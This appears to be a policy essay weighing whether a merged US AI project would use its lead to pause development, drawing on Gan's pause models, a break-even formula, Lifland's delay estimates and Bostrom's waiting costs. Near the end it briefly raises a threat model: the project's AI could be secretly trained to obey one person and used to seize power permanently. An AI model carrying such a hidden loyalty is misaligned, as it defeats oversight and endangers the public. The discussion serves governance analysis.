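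Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares pauses at different times within the 18-month period of automated AI research, again assuming a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A lab that pauses for a year at the start, and moves its compute for capability research to safety, cuts that chance to 15%. Starting the pause later does no better, because the models become more dangerous to keep running and less of the danger is still ahead, where new knowledge could reduce it. By month 17, even a short pause of this kind raises the risk.

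Stronger models don't necessarily make a later pause better. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, pausing immediately is still best. Starting the pause clearly later, around month nine, is best only if half of what researchers learn early also becomes useless for the final models. Even then, waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%.

Gan's results are consistent with Hadshar and Davidson, because the whole 18 months falls at the stage where they want the project to slow down. But the results suggest the project should use its lead as soon as it enters the dangerous range. If it saves its lead for the last few months, it may pause with a very dangerous model already running.

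Some preparations take a long time however capable AI becomes. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. A legislature may draft laws faster with AI's help, but members still have to negotiate, hold votes and give companies time to comply. If a merger leaves six months less for this work, a later slowdown would have to last at least six months to make up for it. It might have to last longer if the project keeps its newest models secret and lawmakers don't know what they are preparing for.

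*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses which problems people can leave for later AI to solve. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value now if AI will soon do it much faster. But limits on who may control advanced AI need to exist before someone has enough power to ignore them. A month late in AI development may therefore be worth more than an earlier month for technical research, but less for law.

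### A simple test

A simple formula shows how likely the slowdown has to be. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose pooling brings the dangerous range forward by *a* months. With probability *p*, the project then uses its lead to delay the more dangerous levels by *m* months, and each of those months is worth *q* early ones. Pooling pays if

*p* × *m* × *q* > *a*

Suppose *a* = 6, *m* = 12 and *q* = 2. If the project has a 50% chance of slowing down, pooling gains the equivalent of 12 early months and loses six, so it is worthwhile. At a 20% chance, the gain is only 4.8 months, which is less than the loss. The gain equals the loss when *p* is 6 / (12 × 2), or 0.25.

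In Gan's scenario, a lab that moves its capability research compute to safety during a pause learns 2.16 times as fast as usual, which implies a *q* of roughly 2 for technical research. For law, *q* would be closer to 1, which would raise the break-even chance to 50%.

If *q* falls over time, as Bostrom expects, a short slowdown could provide most of the benefit. Suppose each of the first three months of a slowdown is worth four early months, and each of the next nine is worth one. A year's slowdown is then worth 21 early months, 12 of them from the first three months.

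The value of *m* depends on the project's lead over foreign rivals. A project that started six months ahead of China and gained six more from pooling could slow down by 12 months, if it were willing to let China draw level. If China also gained six months by centralising, *m* would be 6 and the break-even chance would be 50%. If China stole the project's best model and had enough chips to use it, *m* could fall to almost nothing. In that case, even a certain slowdown would not offset the earlier arrival.

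A year is also roughly how long the leading country could stop before its closest rival caught up, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan says the group puts the current lead at four to eight months, but a rival with fewer chips would presumably take longer to cover the same ground. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also finds that a leader six months ahead can pause for about 12 months, but its model takes that catch-up time as an input, so the finding isn't independent support.

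The lead could also grow without a merger. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by enforcing export controls and stopping Chinese labs from distilling American models. This would not make the dangerous range arrive earlier, so *a* would be zero. But the American labs would still compete with each other, and without a shared pace rule they might not use the extra time for caution.

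### Why the months don't simply add up

The formula gives every month of a long slowdown equal value. But in Gan's model, each month of safety research at the usual rate removes about 8% of the remaining danger, so the first months remove more danger than the last.

Gan's figures can also show what happens if a merger takes away six months of safety research just before the 18-month period. The calculation below compares a merged project that goes at full speed with one that pauses for a year at the start and moves its research compute to safety. It assumes that the lost months would have been as productive as later ones at the usual rate.

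| Risk of catastrophe without a merger | Merger, no slowdown | Merger, one-year pause | Chance of a pause needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 24% | 23% |
| 25% | 38% | 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 16% | 2% | 44% |

At a starting risk of 75%, the required chance that the project will slow down is close to the simple test's 25%, but it is much higher when the starting risk is low. In that case, losing six months to the merger raises the risk by two-thirds, while even a perfect pause can't lower it by more than 100%. When a catastrophe is already likely, losing six months can't make it much likelier, so the gamble looks better. People who are fairly optimistic about AI therefore need more confidence that the project will slow down before they support a merger for this reason.

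A project could make a slowdown more likely by deciding in advance what would trigger one. Bostrom models safety tests that developers repeat as their system improves. Under the best policy, they launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. But he notes that testing helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. A merged project would have no domestic rival pressing it to ignore a failed test, but a government that wants to win might still do so.

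### A pause in one activity

In the test, *m* is the delay to dangerous capabilities, which can be much shorter than the pause that causes it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported at the end of November 2026 that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model until at least January. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

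Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The company's other research continues, so it can keep finding better methods while the training run waits. The delay may still help with security, which is one of the reasons Amodei gave for it.

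On these figures, only about 6% of the pause turns into delay. If the same ratio held for a year-long pause in initial training, a joint project would delay dangerous capabilities by about three weeks, which is far too little to offset arriving six months early. A longer pause would probably cause more delay per week, because researchers would run out of useful work without a new model, but nobody has published an estimate.

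A short waiting period can have more effect, if it applies to every new model. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The delays build up because each model would start helping to develop its successor later.

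A merged project that wanted a 12-month slowdown would therefore need to restrict how it used AI for research as well as when it trained new models. It would probably also have to limit the compute for experiments. Lifland doubts that even a full year would be enough. He thinks that getting to very low risk would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. If China refused, he would have the United States go as slowly as it could without losing. That fallback uses the American lead to slow down, much as Hadshar and Davidson suggest, but it doesn't require a merger.

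### What waiting costs

The test measures only time to prepare, so it leaves out what people lose while they wait. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it if they survive its launch. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

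That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that developers can wait while safety improves, he finds that a delay is often worthwhile, usually for less than ten years. The delay should be short if safety research is very fast, because the danger soon falls, and also if it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. After AGI exists, the best pause in his scenarios often lasts months or a few years. Many of these results would fit a joint project that used a 12-month lead to pause and then continued, but not one that kept waiting until it was nearly certain of safety.

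Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He acknowledges that someone who also cares about future generations could accept very long delays if the delays made human survival more likely. His conclusions have angered some people who worry about AI risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

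Waiting also leaves people exposed to other dangers. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) points out that superintelligence could reduce the risk from other technologies, such as engineered viruses. Delaying it would probably lower the total risk if AI is much more dangerous than everything else combined, and raise the total if AI is much less dangerous. Bostrom adds that AI just short of AGI could make the waiting period more dangerous by helping more people build biological weapons or by raising the chance of war.

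A joint project can't stop this by slowing down, because other developers would continue. If the project had arrived six months early, some of its methods might reach them early too. Its most advanced model might be safe on its servers while a less careful developer released a slightly weaker one. That would lower *q* in the test, because the late months would bring new dangers as well as better research.

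### Who would control the lead

The test also leaves out what the people in charge might do with their lead, which is the main reason Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose centralising. A single project could keep the most capable AI to itself, since it would not have to sell its best models to keep up with a competitor. It would probably also work more closely with the US government than several companies would, and fewer outside experts would be able to expose wrongdoing. Someone could secretly train the project's AI to obey a particular person and use it to seize power permanently.

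Hadshar and Davidson also expect less benefit from the merger than its supporters do, because they think China would respond and regulation could control much of the harmful racing among separate American labs. But they acknowledge that they could be wrong if China doesn't have enough chips to respond, regulation fails, or good security is possible only at a single project.

It also matters that they put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. In the calculation based on Gan's figures, a merged project with a 50% chance of pausing lowers a 10% risk only to about 9%. If the merger also raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by two percentage points, someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad would oppose it. If the risk starts at 75%, the same merger lowers it to 57%, and that person might accept a much larger increase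 in the chance of dictatorship.

Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. For example, a joint project could do only the initial training and safety testing and let private companies adapt its models and sell them. As another safeguard, they discuss requiring the leading developer to sell other developers any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, this rule would limit the leader's advantage over the buyers to about nine months. Applying the rule to a joint project would make it harder for a few people to seize power but would also leave the project less time to slow down.
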